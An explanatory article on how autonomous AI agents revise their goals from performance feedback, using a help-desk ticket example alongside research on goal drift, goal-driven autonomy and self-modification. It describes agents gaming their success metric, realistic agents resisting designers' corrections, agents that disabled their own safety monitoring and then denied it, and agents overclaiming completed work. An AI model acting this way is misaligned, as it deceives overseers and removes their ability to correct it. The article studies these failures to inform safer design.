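# How autonomous agents adjust their goals from performance feedback, and how this goes wrong

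## What it means for an agent to revise its goals

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Today it is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, connected to tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a customer database. While it works, the agent can receive information about how well it has done so far, called the feedback signal, which influences what it does next. In some systems, the signal also influences the agent's goals. The agent may raise or lower a target, exchange one subgoal (an intermediate goal) for another, pick its next practice task or rewrite its own instructions. Goal revision means any change an agent makes to a target, a subgoal or a higher goal in response to feedback.

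An agent can benefit from revising its goals, because some goals turn out to be unattainable and others stop being worth attaining. For this reason, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, count re-setting goals as part of control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. But an agent that can change its own standard of success can improve its record just by changing that standard, even if nothing else improves.

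Suppose a company has 700 open tickets, each a customer's request for help, and deploys a help-desk agent to solve these customers' problems within ten days. Solved problems are the intended outcome, which is what the people who deployed the agent want to happen in the world. The company cannot easily observe whether a problem has been solved, because many customers never write back, so it counts closed tickets. The agent marks a ticket closed once it has sent the customer a full answer. Tickets closed per day is the success metric, the quantity that somebody measures and treats as success in place of the intended outcome. The target is the level of this metric that the agent tries to reach, in this case 70 a day. The evaluator is whatever turns evidence about performance into a verdict or a score. Here it is the ticketing software, which adds up the closed tickets every evening. Elsewhere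 it may be a test, a person, a measuring instrument or a second language model, called a judge model.

### The loop

On the first day, the agent reads tickets, looks up accounts and writes answers. In the evening, the software counts 50 closed tickets. The agent compares this with the target and finds a shortfall of 20. Then it changes something, and the loop starts again the next day.

Control engineers write the simplest version of the last two steps as u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)), an equation that *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies to language-model agents. The reference r is the desired level (70), y is the measured output (50), u is the correction, and K, the gain, sets how large the correction is for a given gap. If the company lets the agent open one extra parallel session for every ten missing tickets, K is one tenth, and a shortfall of 20 adds two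 sessions. This assumes that the agent uses the feedback in its next decision. Wang and colleagues describe a common failure, "feedback blindness", in which a language model repeats its old plan as if the latest result had never arrived.

A thermostat runs the same loop, but a person chooses the temperature and, as Chin and colleagues point out, the thermostat sets no goals of its own. In the equation, feedback changes u but not r. An agent revises its goal when feedback changes r as well. Wang and colleagues propose designing agents with a separate loop for each kind of change. A fast inner loop holds the current goal steady through routine trouble, and a slow outer loop reconsiders the goal only when the inner loop keeps failing. The outer loop may then reformulate the goal, split it into new subgoals or ask a human. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent that mixes the two kinds of change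 becomes either too rigid or prone to uncontrolled drift. The warning comes from a position paper and rests on an analogy with older control theory, but it fits the help-desk case well enough. One bad afternoon is a reason to work differently, and a bad week is perhaps a reason to ask whether 70 a day was ever feasible.

Commercial coding agents already contain a simple form of the inner loop. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a user types /goal followed by a condition, such as working through a backlog of issues until the queue is empty. After each turn, a small, fast judge model reads the condition and the conversation so far and returns a verdict with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent begins another turn and uses the reason as guidance. A verdict of "met" or "impossible" clears the goal, and "impossible" also leaves a failed entry in the transcript.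 The judge model doesn't run commands or open files, so it can assess only what the agent has brought into the conversation.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a corresponding command. A sample goal in OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* is to bring p95 latency (the waiting time that 95 percent of requests stay within) below 120 milliseconds without breaking the correctness tests. The target is 120 milliseconds, and a benchmark supplies the measurement. Latency doesn't measure whether the program is correct, which is also part of the intended outcome, so the tests check that. The goal is not complete if latency falls only from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it falls below 120 but the tests fail.

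### Five things that feedback can change

In the Codex example, feedback changes only the work. With the help-desk agent, it can change other things too. People tend to call all of these changes "adapting", so it helps to take them one at a time.

The agent can change its plan, for example by sorting the queue and answering all the password resets together. The target remains 70 and the customers are no worse off, so the agent has adapted without revising its goal. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating language-model agents, tests for this kind of adaptation within a single session. To pass, an agent must identify the type of error and switch strategy instead of repeating the same failed call.

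The agent can change its target, and the same evidence supports raising or lowering it. After the first day, 650 tickets remain with nine days left, so the agent could raise the target to about 72 a day to meet the deadline. It could also lower the target to 50, the number it handled that day, in which case the whole job would take fourteen days.

A subgoal is a goal that an agent adopts because it serves a higher one. If 120 of the remaining tickets come from a single billing fault, the agent may drop the subgoal of answering the oldest tickets first and adopt the subgoal of getting the fault repaired. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) gives examples from systems that work with images. Inner Monologue, which plans how a robot should handle objects, revises its subgoals when a hidden object comes into view. GenArtist inspects a picture it has generated and adds edits to correct whatever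 is missing or misplaced. The overall goal stays the same in both systems.

Changing how success is measured is not, strictly speaking, goal revision, since no target, subgoal or higher goal changes, but it can have a larger effect than changing any of them. Suppose that from the second day a ticket counts as closed once the agent sends a first acknowledgement, rather than a full answer. The target is still 70 a day, but meeting it takes much less work. A new measure can also be an improvement, as when the company counts only tickets that no customer reopens within a week, which brings the success metric closer to the intended outcome.

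Finally, an agent can change its highest goal. The help-desk agent might come to pursue a short queue instead of solved problems, and making the contact form hard for customers to find would then serve its goal. Chin and colleagues give a human example. A job applicant who has failed with one application can send more, which changes a subgoal, or can give up on "getting a job" and claim unemployment benefits or retire early, which changes the highest goal.

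An agent's goal can change without anyone deciding to change it. Goal drift is the gradual departure from an assigned goal without an authorised change, and Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism for it in language-model agents. As observations, partial results and error messages accumulate in the text that the model reads, the original task becomes a shrinking share of that text, and the model's behaviour depends more on the most recent parts. A help-desk agent that has spent six hours processing queue statistics could shift in this way from "solve problems" to "shorten the queue", without any single step that looks like a decision.

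### Where a change stays

How much a revised goal matters depends a good deal on how long it lasts, which depends on where the system stores it.

The most temporary place for a revised goal is the context of the current run, which is the text the model works from, including instructions, conversation and tool results. If the agent lowers its target to 50 here, the new figure disappears when the run ends. OpenAI chose something close to this for Codex. It stores a goal with the thread, the single line of work the goal belongs to, and keeps it out of global memory and project instructions. A user can pause the thread and resume it later, but the goal does not spread to other work.

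The memory files, standing instructions, saved skills and control code around the model are more lasting, since they carry over from one run to the next. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, call these the harness. They describe its revision as cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, Hₜ), where c is the harness, H is the record of past tasks, outputs and rewards, and f is the procedure that turns the old harness into the new one. The model itself does not change. If the help-desk agent writes "aim for 50 a day" into its notes, it will read this as an instruction in tomorrow's run, quite possibly without the reasons for it. One harness also serves many tasks, so an edit the agent made for billing questions will apply to refunds too. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such text gives attackers a distinct opening because it persists across sessions.

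The deepest place to revise an agent's goals is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. The usual method for changing them in response to performance is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a reward function scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In symbols, the model is a policy π that produces an output y for an input x, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward R(x, y).

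If the company trained its agent with a reward for every closed ticket, the agent might develop a general tendency to close tickets early, which nobody could remove by deleting a line in a file. Deployed agents seldom learn this way from day to day. According to Chen and colleagues, retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and training it on a handful of recent interactions erodes its general abilities. This is why so much current work on self-improving agents concerns the harness.

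### Where the idea comes from

The loop is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener made feedback the centre of cybernetics, his general science of control and communication, in 1948, and W. Ross Ashby soon added the two-level arrangement that Wang and colleagues borrow. Psychologists then applied the loop to people. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, in *On the self-regulation of behavior* (1998), describe human action in terms of feedback processes and a hierarchy of goals, and ask when people keep trying and when they disengage. *Using Feedback to Promote Physical Activity* explains that, under this theory, a walker who learns that she has fallen short of 10,000 steps should try harder, but one who learns that she has exceeded them may ease off, since she can evidently reach the goal with less effort. People also change the goals themselves. *Revising Career Goals on LinkedIn*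 cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies, mainly of university students, in which participants raised their goals after success and lowered them after failure.

Economics reached the same idea through Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which replaced the perfectly calculating "economic man" with a chooser who looks for an option that is good enough, meaning one that meets an aspiration level. This level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of subsequent research. Around 2010, researchers in robotics and planning built goal revision into software under the name goal-driven autonomy, in which an agent may choose a new goal when it meets something its plan did not predict. Long-running language-model agents are more recent. The /goal command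 reached Codex on 30 April 2026, as Willison noted in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026).

### Closing the gap

Simon wrote that a failed search would "depress the aspiration level and bring satisfactory solutions into existence". The chooser then succeeds even though nothing in the world has improved. He also described the alternative of keeping the level where it is and widening the search, which he associated with more persistent organisms. His own example is a man selling a house who gradually adjusts his price to the offers he receives. Lowering the price is often sensible, and the seller takes the loss himself, whereas customers are the ones who suffer if the help-desk agent lowers its aspiration level.

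By the evening of the first day, the agent had closed 50 tickets against a target of 70. Suppose those 50 customers did get their problems solved. The gap can close in three ways. The agent can solve 70 problems a day from then on. It can lower its target to 50, which closes the gap at once, but if the pace holds, 200 tickets are still open on the tenth day. Or the measure can change. If acknowledgements count as closures, the software can report 70 a day from the start and an empty queue on the tenth day, while 200 customers still have the problem they wrote about. When an agent brings about this change itself, it is reward hacking, which means raising the success metric by means that do not serve the intended outcome. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

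In each case r − y reaches zero, so the gap alone does not show which of them has happened. A designer cannot simply forbid everything except doing better, because the tickets may be harder than the company assumed, making 50 a day realistic, or the old way of counting may have been poor. Judging a revision requires evidence from outside the loop, starting with whether the customers still have their problems.

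## Deciding which goals the agent may change

Outside evidence can show whether a particular revision was good, but someone has to decide beforehand which revisions the agent may make. Goal-driven autonomy is a good place to start because it describes how an agent gets from an unexpected event to a new goal.

### From a surprise to a new goal

*Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) divides goal-driven autonomy into four steps. The agent detects a discrepancy between what it observes and what its plan led it to expect, looks for an explanation, formulates one or more goals that suit the explanation, and selects which goals to pursue. It then plans again and continues until the next discrepancy.

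They adapt an example from Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, in which a naval convoy is delivering equipment and an escort vessel comes across an unknown contact. The plan did not predict one, so the agent registers a discrepancy and looks for an explanation. The evidence so far fits several, since the contact could be a fishing boat or a submarine. The agent's candidate goals are to abort the mission and send the vessels back to port, or to hold the convoy in place and send the escorts to identify the contact. Turning back would protect the ships but give up the delivery, while holding would delay the delivery but let it go ahead if the contact proves harmless.

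Sending the escorts adds a subgoal to the delivery, whereas returning to port replaces the delivery. A commander might well leave the first decision to the agent and reserve the second. The four steps don't distinguish between these decisions, so the agent's choice depends on its rule for selecting goals. Dannenhauer and colleagues mention one system that gives each goal a priority from zero to ten and another that compares expected benefit with expected cost. Their own agent picks the goal it is closest to achieving. That rule is good enough for a study of expectations, but it would be a poor one for the help desk because it favours whatever is nearly finished.

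An agent that treats every small deviation as a discrepancy will reconsider its goals all the time. One earlier system, for an underwater vehicle, predicted a range for quantities such as speed instead of an exact value, and reasoned about its goals only when a reading fell outside that range. For the help-desk agent, with a target of 70 closed tickets, a sensible range would probably include 66 but perhaps not 50.

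Molineaux and colleagues built an agent called ARTUE on this pattern and tested it in a Navy training simulation, though not on the convoy. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) lists three scenarios. In the first, the agent identifies nearby ships until a submarine attacks, which adds the goal of finding and destroying it. In the second, the agent carries cargo until a storm adds the goals of seeking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship. In the third, it hunts a submarine while sweeping the mines that the submarine lays. Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components, including goal management, contributed.

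McKenney and Ruml consider this weak evidence that an agent needs a separate component for reasoning about goals. They point out that an engine stops when its carburettor is removed, but fuel injection might have done the job better. In their alternative, each bad event has a cost, and the agent's only goal is to keep the total cost low. The agent samples possible states of the world that fit its observations, plans in each of them, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. They tested this on a small grid where a Navy ship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. The cost is 1 for each move and 80 for each cargo ship destroyed. The planner began patrolling without being given that goal. Across 200 random worlds, it did better than fixed patrols and patrols that react to attacks, and worse only than a planner that could see the submarines.

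ARTUE was not run in the same world, so the comparison with goal-driven autonomy remains indirect. The two designs are closer on what the agent may change than the dispute suggests. People wrote ARTUE's rules for producing new goals and the numbers that rank those goals, and people also wrote the planner's costs. Both agents can rearrange their subgoals freely but cannot change these rules, numbers or costs, so a person has to get them right in advance.

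### Exchanging an impossible goal for a similar one

Neither design by itself prevents an agent from adopting a new goal unrelated to the old one. In *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems*, Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta (2017) restrict the choice with goal transformations, operations that turn a goal into a similar one. They write the process as a function, g′ = β(s, g), which takes the state of the world s and the current goal g and returns a goal g′. One permitted operation, the identity transformation, leaves the goal unchanged. Another, generalization, replaces a demanding condition with its parent in a hierarchy of conditions. Its inverse, specialization, makes a goal stricter.

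The test case is a simulated agent that builds towers out of blocks. Its goal is a tower of four blocks with mortar in all three joints, but it has only one piece of mortar, so its planner finds no plan. A second layer of the program, which monitors the planner, detects the failure and adopts its own goal of giving the planner an achievable goal. It then generalizes two of the three conditions from "stable on" (with mortar) to "on" (without). The agent can now build a tower with one mortared joint.

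Aiming only to "have an achievable goal" is dangerous, since the easiest goal would satisfy that aim best. Limiting the operations the agent may use makes the aim safe here. The agent may replace a mortared joint with a plain one, but not a tower with a heap.

Each block in a finished tower earns one point, and each mortared joint earns another. The full tower is worth seven points and the revised one five. When there is too little mortar for the full tower, an agent that pursues only that goal builds nothing and scores zero. Cox and colleagues collected 260 runs with different amounts of mortar and different numbers of goals. With enough mortar, changing goals made no difference. When mortar was scarce, the agent that could change its goals scored higher, and the score of the agent with fixed goals fell as low as zero. The rules of the game largely guarantee this outcome, so the experiment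 shows that the mechanism works but doesn't show that the agent has good judgement about when to settle for less. Cox and colleagues expressed every result as a percentage of what fully mortared towers would have earned, so the agent could lower its goal without lowering the standard they applied to it.

Changing the goal is also only one of several possible responses. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) describes a vehicle that a current pushes off its preferred path. The vehicle can repair its plan, plan again from scratch, postpone the goal or replace it with another. It can also widen the band of positions that it treats as normal and ignore any deviation inside it. Widening the band takes little effort but does not correct the vehicle's position. Roberts and colleagues separate the preferred path, which the vehicle should follow if possible,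 from an outer boundary that it must never cross. Adjusting the vehicle's expectations does not move this boundary.

### Layers of permission

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) extends the idea of a fixed outer boundary to language-model agents by arranging an agent's goals in five layers. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but may not override it.

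| Layer | Content | What it might be at the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| G₀ | Safety constitution, which stays fixed | Never show one customer's data to another |
| G₁ | Founding mission | Get customers' problems solved |
| G₂ | The owner's goal | Clear these 700 tickets in ten days |
| G₃ | Improvement goal drawn from experience | Get better at billing questions |
| G₄ | Current task | Answer this ticket |

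When the owner has not set a new goal, the agent may derive a subgoal from its experience and adopt it without approval if the subgoal lies within the higher goals, adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria, carries a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The agent needs the owner's approval to change the founding mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the ceiling on its autonomy or its effect on the outside world. It has no write access to the permissions themselves, the evaluator's rules, the audit records or the means of shutting it down. The scheme deliberately lets the agent reduce its own autonomy at once when risk or uncertainty rises, but the agent cannot raise it past the owner's ceiling.

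At the help desk, these rules would let the agent work on the 120 billing tickets before the oldest ones, because the change serves the owner's goal and the agent can undo it the next morning. If the agent needs access to the billing system to repair the billing fault, it would have to ask, because that adds a permission. It would also have to ask before lowering its target to 50 a day, because that would loosen the owner's ten-day deadline. It could not choose to count an acknowledgement as a closed ticket, because the counting rule belongs to the evaluator.

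Yang describes a design but reports no implementation or controlled study with people, so there are no measurements of how often such an agent would stay within its layers or interrupt its owner. Other researchers' work on goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent outside its training conditions while pursuing the wrong goal, supports separating the layers but doesn't show that Yang's scheme would succeed. Some of the scheme's tests look easy to automate, since software can check a budget or a list of permissions. It is harder to check whether a subgoal lies within a higher goal. "Shorten the queue" might be a narrower version of "solve problems" or a replacement for it, and a judge model could have as much trouble as the agent telling which.

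### Why an agent might choose the easier goal

A long-standing argument holds that restricting which goals an agent may change should be unnecessary. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent has reason to protect its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent also work towards it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for some agents but not others.

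The agent is an ideal planner. At every step, it chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will hold at the next step. A utility function gives each possible history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the utilities of all future steps, multiplying by the discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, once more for each successive step, so that later steps count for less. The result depends on which utility function the agent uses to calculate this sum.

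Suppose that the agent scores each future step by the function it will hold by then. One option is to adopt a function that returns 1 whatever happens. Every step then scores 1, and the total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No step can score more than 1, so the agent can't do better than adopting the trivial goal. Its actions in the world then no longer affect its score. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent hedonistic. Their example is a chess program that communicates through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its own utility to 1, so it no longer needs to play good chess.

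Suppose instead that the agent predicts how its future self will behave but scores that behaviour by its current function. Everitt and colleagues call this agent realistic. It can foresee that a version of itself with the trivial goal would have no reason to win at chess, and it leaves its goal alone because its current function assigns little value to a future of lost games.

An invented help desk example shows the size of the difference. Suppose the queue never ends, a day's utility is the number of problems solved divided by 70 (with a maximum of 1), and γ is 0.9. An agent that keeps this goal and solves 50 problems a day scores about 0.71 each day, or 7.1 in total. Assume that after switching to the trivial goal it would solve nothing from the second day on. The hedonistic agent scores the switch at 10 and switches. The realistic agent scores it at only 0.71, because only the first day's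 work counts, so it keeps its original goal.

Everitt and colleagues prove the general result for realistic agents step by step. They assume the agent acts optimally by its original utility function and is about to choose how its successor will act. Choosing a successor that would act worse after even one observation the agent thinks possible lowers the expected total utility, so an optimal agent will not do it. The successor therefore acts optimally too, and the same argument applies to its own successor. Everitt and colleagues also examine an agent that uses its current utility function but plans as if its behaviour could never change. This "ignorant" agent scores a harmful modification the same as no modification, so it may ruin itself by accident.

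The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows which of its actions will modify it, and that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on the modifications as such. It also assumes that nobody else changes the agent's goal and that the original utility function captures what the designers want. The theorem covers only changes to the goal. A realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins, which is a separate problem of tampering with the measure.

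Even where the assumptions hold, a realistic agent protects a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one, and Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers meant its goal to improve through learning, it has an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. This is the main theoretical case for requiring outside permission to change goals. Scoring by the current goal stops the agent from drifting towards easy goals, but it doesn't ensure that the right people can change the goal when they should. A modest lesson for ordinary systems is that whoever evaluates a proposed revision, whether the agent or somebody else, should score it by the goal in force before the change.

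### How agents lose a goal in practice

Language-model agents are not ideal planners, and in experiments they tend to lose their goals without any calculation of this kind. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the role of portfolio manager at a fictional investment firm and instructed it to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then traded for up to 30 simulated quarters while news articles and emails from stakeholders argued for profit, though none directly ordered it to change its goal. In other runs, the agent was instructed to pursue profit and the messages argued for reducing emissions.

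The drift score is the share of the budget that went into stocks fitting the goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share that did so under pressure. If the first is 80 percent and the second 60 percent, the score is 0.2. Zero means no drift, and the maximum is 1. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Adding that this was the agent's only goal, and that it should ignore the other consideration completely, reduced drift significantly in every case. The most effective pressure messages appealed to the model's training to be helpful. For example, an email explaining how higher returns would help pensioners worked better than a blunt demand.

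A second experiment tested something closer to a subgoal. The instructions told the agent to pursue profit first, as a temporary means, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the less well the agents returned to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. After 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no purchases that counted as drift in any of 240 runs. Its only lapses were slight failures to sell. The other models also drifted more by keeping what they had bought for the old goal than by buying the wrong things for the new one.

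These experiments bear on Wang and colleagues' proposal that the original task influences an agent less as it becomes a smaller share of the text. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift fell sharply for nearly every model, so length alone does not explain much. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, the agents became more likely to continue producing nonsense as the number of examples grew. This suggests that an agent drifts mainly by continuing the pattern of its own past behaviour. Arike and colleagues treat the evidence as suggestive only, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a help-desk agent that has closed easy tickets all morning is at risk of drift because it has so many examples of doing so, and repeating "solve problems"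 at the top of its instructions will help only up to a point.

Newer models held up better in the same simulation, but most did not reliably recover from drift inherited from another model. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with and without extended reasoning, alongside the older GPT-4o mini. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 steps. Each model then took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

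In a harder version, the old model completed a 32-step temporary phase and then ran for another ten steps before the handover. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones, much as the 2024 models had done. Agents routinely continue another agent's work or read long histories back from their own notes. A help desk could check its current agent carefully and still inherit drift from the cheaper one it used last month.

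Menon and colleagues also tested the reverse case, a legitimate change of goal. The same model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the experimenters rewrote its standing instructions to call for lower emissions and watched ten more steps. This is much like a company editing an agent's instructions halfway through a job. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Claude mostly succeeded. The experimenters did not announce the change in a separate message, so the models that failed may have missed it.

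Resistance to outside pressure and responsiveness to the owner's new instructions therefore need separate tests. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted outside pressure but failed to follow its owner's new instruction, while standard Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the new instruction but picked up another agent's drift. Obedience in a simple test was also not a good predictor of resistance to drift. When a user's message flatly contradicted the standing instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the instructions in every run and Qwen3-235B came next, yet Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to inheriting drift.

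The results depend a good deal on the setting. In a second simulation, agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. They were told to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to go by medical need. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The drift score depends only on the order of the queue, so an agent scores worse for treating the sickest patient first and gets no credit for objecting to the instruction. Both teams used two starkly opposed goals and tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The pattern of failures is probably more durable, particularly the tendency to leave old commitments in place.

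Plans and final checks only partly protect against drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can depart from a sound plan, and that a final check may find the departure only after most of the work is done. Drift is hard to catch earlier because each action looks plausible in context. The paper proposes a second agent that monitors the work in progress and is trained by reinforcement learning to detect and correct drift.

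### Holding on for too long

The agent that insisted on mortar in every joint had the opposite fault, but this lowered only its own score. Persistence can also harm others when an agent treats a limit as an obstacle to finishing its task. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents later falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that an agent pursues its task further than it should, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

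If over-persistence is the right description, the agents kept pursuing their task and overrode a limit that ranked above it, without necessarily changing any goal. A rule about which goals an agent may change would then not have stopped them, but permissions they could not edit might have. The false denial fits this description less well, since it is not clear how it would have advanced the task. The description also leaves open whether the agents misread their instructions or knowingly went past the limit. Clearer instructions could help if they misread, but an agent that knowingly goes past a limit needs a barrier to stop it.

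### Revise, persist or ask

An agent should keep pursuing its goal when the result is within the range it had reason to expect, or when it has not yet tried another way to reach the goal. It should also keep the goal when the pressure to change it comes from material it encounters while working, such as a customer's complaint or an earlier agent's record, rather than from someone with authority over the goal. The agent must never bypass a restriction to reach its goal. If it has no other way to continue, it must stop and report.

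The agent may revise a goal on its own if it can name a cause that makes the goal unattainable or pointless, and if the replacement serves the same higher goal and passes tests like Yang's. The comparison between the old and new goals should use the goal in force before the change. Results should still be measured against the original goal, as in the mortar experiments, so that it remains clear when the agent has settled for less.

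The agent should ask first when the change would loosen something that the owner or other people rely on, require new access, be hard to undo, or affect how anyone measures success. It should also ask when it cannot tell which of two explanations is true and they call for different goals. In the meantime, it should take the step that keeps both options open, as in the convoy example. When an owner changes the goal, somebody should check the agent's next few actions, including whether it has undone what it did for the old goal. These criteria are an interpretation of where agents went wrong, and none of the experiments described here tested them as a set.

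On the first evening, the help-desk agent has seen only one day's shortfall and has several ways of working left to try, so it should keep the target and change its plan. Suppose it reorders the queue, requests the billing repair, and still closes only 50 tickets a day. After five days, 450 tickets remain, and the agent would have to close 90 a day to meet the deadline. By then it has good evidence that the goal is out of reach, but the company promised its customers the ten-day deadline, so the agent should report the figures and ask whether the company wants to extend the deadline, pay for more sessions, or accept that some customers will still be waiting on the tenth day.

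## Choosing the feedback signal and who judges progress

The help-desk agent's figures on the fifth evening come from a count of closed tickets, which measures how many full answers the agent has sent but not how many worked. To find that out, the company could check its account records, ask the customers, have a second model read the conversations, or rely on the agent's own report. These sources can disagree widely, and an agent that uses the wrong one will adjust its goals in the wrong direction.

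### Six candidate signals

The table compares six signals as they might work at a help desk. Delay is the time between the work and its evaluation. Noise is variation unrelated to the quality of the work, and coverage is how much of the intended outcome the signal measures. The last two columns show who can alter the signal and whether the evaluator can observe the outcome itself or only a description of it.

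| Signal | Delay | Noise | Coverage | Who can alter it | Can the evaluator observe the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in the world (no repeat request within a week) | Days or weeks | High in small samples | Every customer, if the company links its channels | Whoever controls the records | Yes, as far as the records reflect it |
| Test (a script confirms that the refund is in the account) | Seconds | Low | Only what the test's author thought of | Anyone with write access to the test | Only the part it checks |
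| Human rating (a customer survey) | Minutes to days | High, because people differ | Those who answer | The raters, and an agent that learns to please them | Sometimes |
| Judge model | Seconds | Moderate | Every conversation | Whoever writes its instructions, and the agent through the text it supplies | Not without access to the records |
| The agent's own report | None | Low, but often because the report is always favourable | Whatever the agent mentions | The agent | Only what it has checked |
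| Rate of progress | The time between two measurements | Higher than in the signal it comes from | Same as that signal | Same as that signal | Same as that signal |

The signals closest to the intended outcome tend to arrive last. If a ticket counts as solved only when the customer has not written again within a week, the agent learns about the first day's tickets on the eighth day, with two days left to change anything. A test is much faster but can miss part of the job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent reported all tasks complete. But for any table that already had a certain kind of key, its code stopped before creating the indexes. An agent that can read the tests may also tailor its work to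 them.

Rate of progress is the change in one of the other signals between two dates. It helps show whether the current approach is still working, since a success rate of 80 percent doesn't by itself show whether the agent has just climbed from 60 or has been at 80 for a week. If the signal is flat, the agent may be stuck or may have reached the best result available.

### What fifty tickets can show

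Suppose the company picks 50 closed tickets at random and phones the customers, and 40 of them confirm that their problem is gone. The estimated success rate is 80 percent. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. The true rate could easily lie anywhere between 69 and 91 percent.

The agent then changes its plan, and a second sample of 50 scores about five points higher. Because both samples are uncertain, the standard error of the difference between them is larger than that of either sample, at nearly 8 points. Chance alone could easily produce a five-point rise. For a rise from 80 to 85 percent to equal two standard errors, the company would need about 460 tickets from before the change and 460 from after it, but it has only 700 in all.

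Keeping a change whenever the next sample looks better would work badly here. With samples of 50, the company would keep a change that has no effect about 45 percent of the time and discard a real five-point improvement about 30 percent of the time. Larger samples reduce both errors, but they do not correct a biased sample. If dissatisfied customers seldom answer the phone, the company will overestimate satisfaction as much with 500 calls as with 50.

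The count of closed tickets has no sampling error because the software counts every ticket. This makes it look more dependable than a survey of 50 people, but it measures something different from the survey.

### Taking the agent's word

The agent's own report is available immediately and takes no extra work to collect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) checked such reports against the record of what the agents had done. The study gave twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's context window, and the prompts did not encourage the agents to cheat or conceal anything.

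In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though seeing a single distinctive line was enough to count as touching a file. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. The combined rate of misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Smyth and colleagues make no assumption about whether the agents meant to mislead, and their intent makes little difference to someone choosing a feedback signal.

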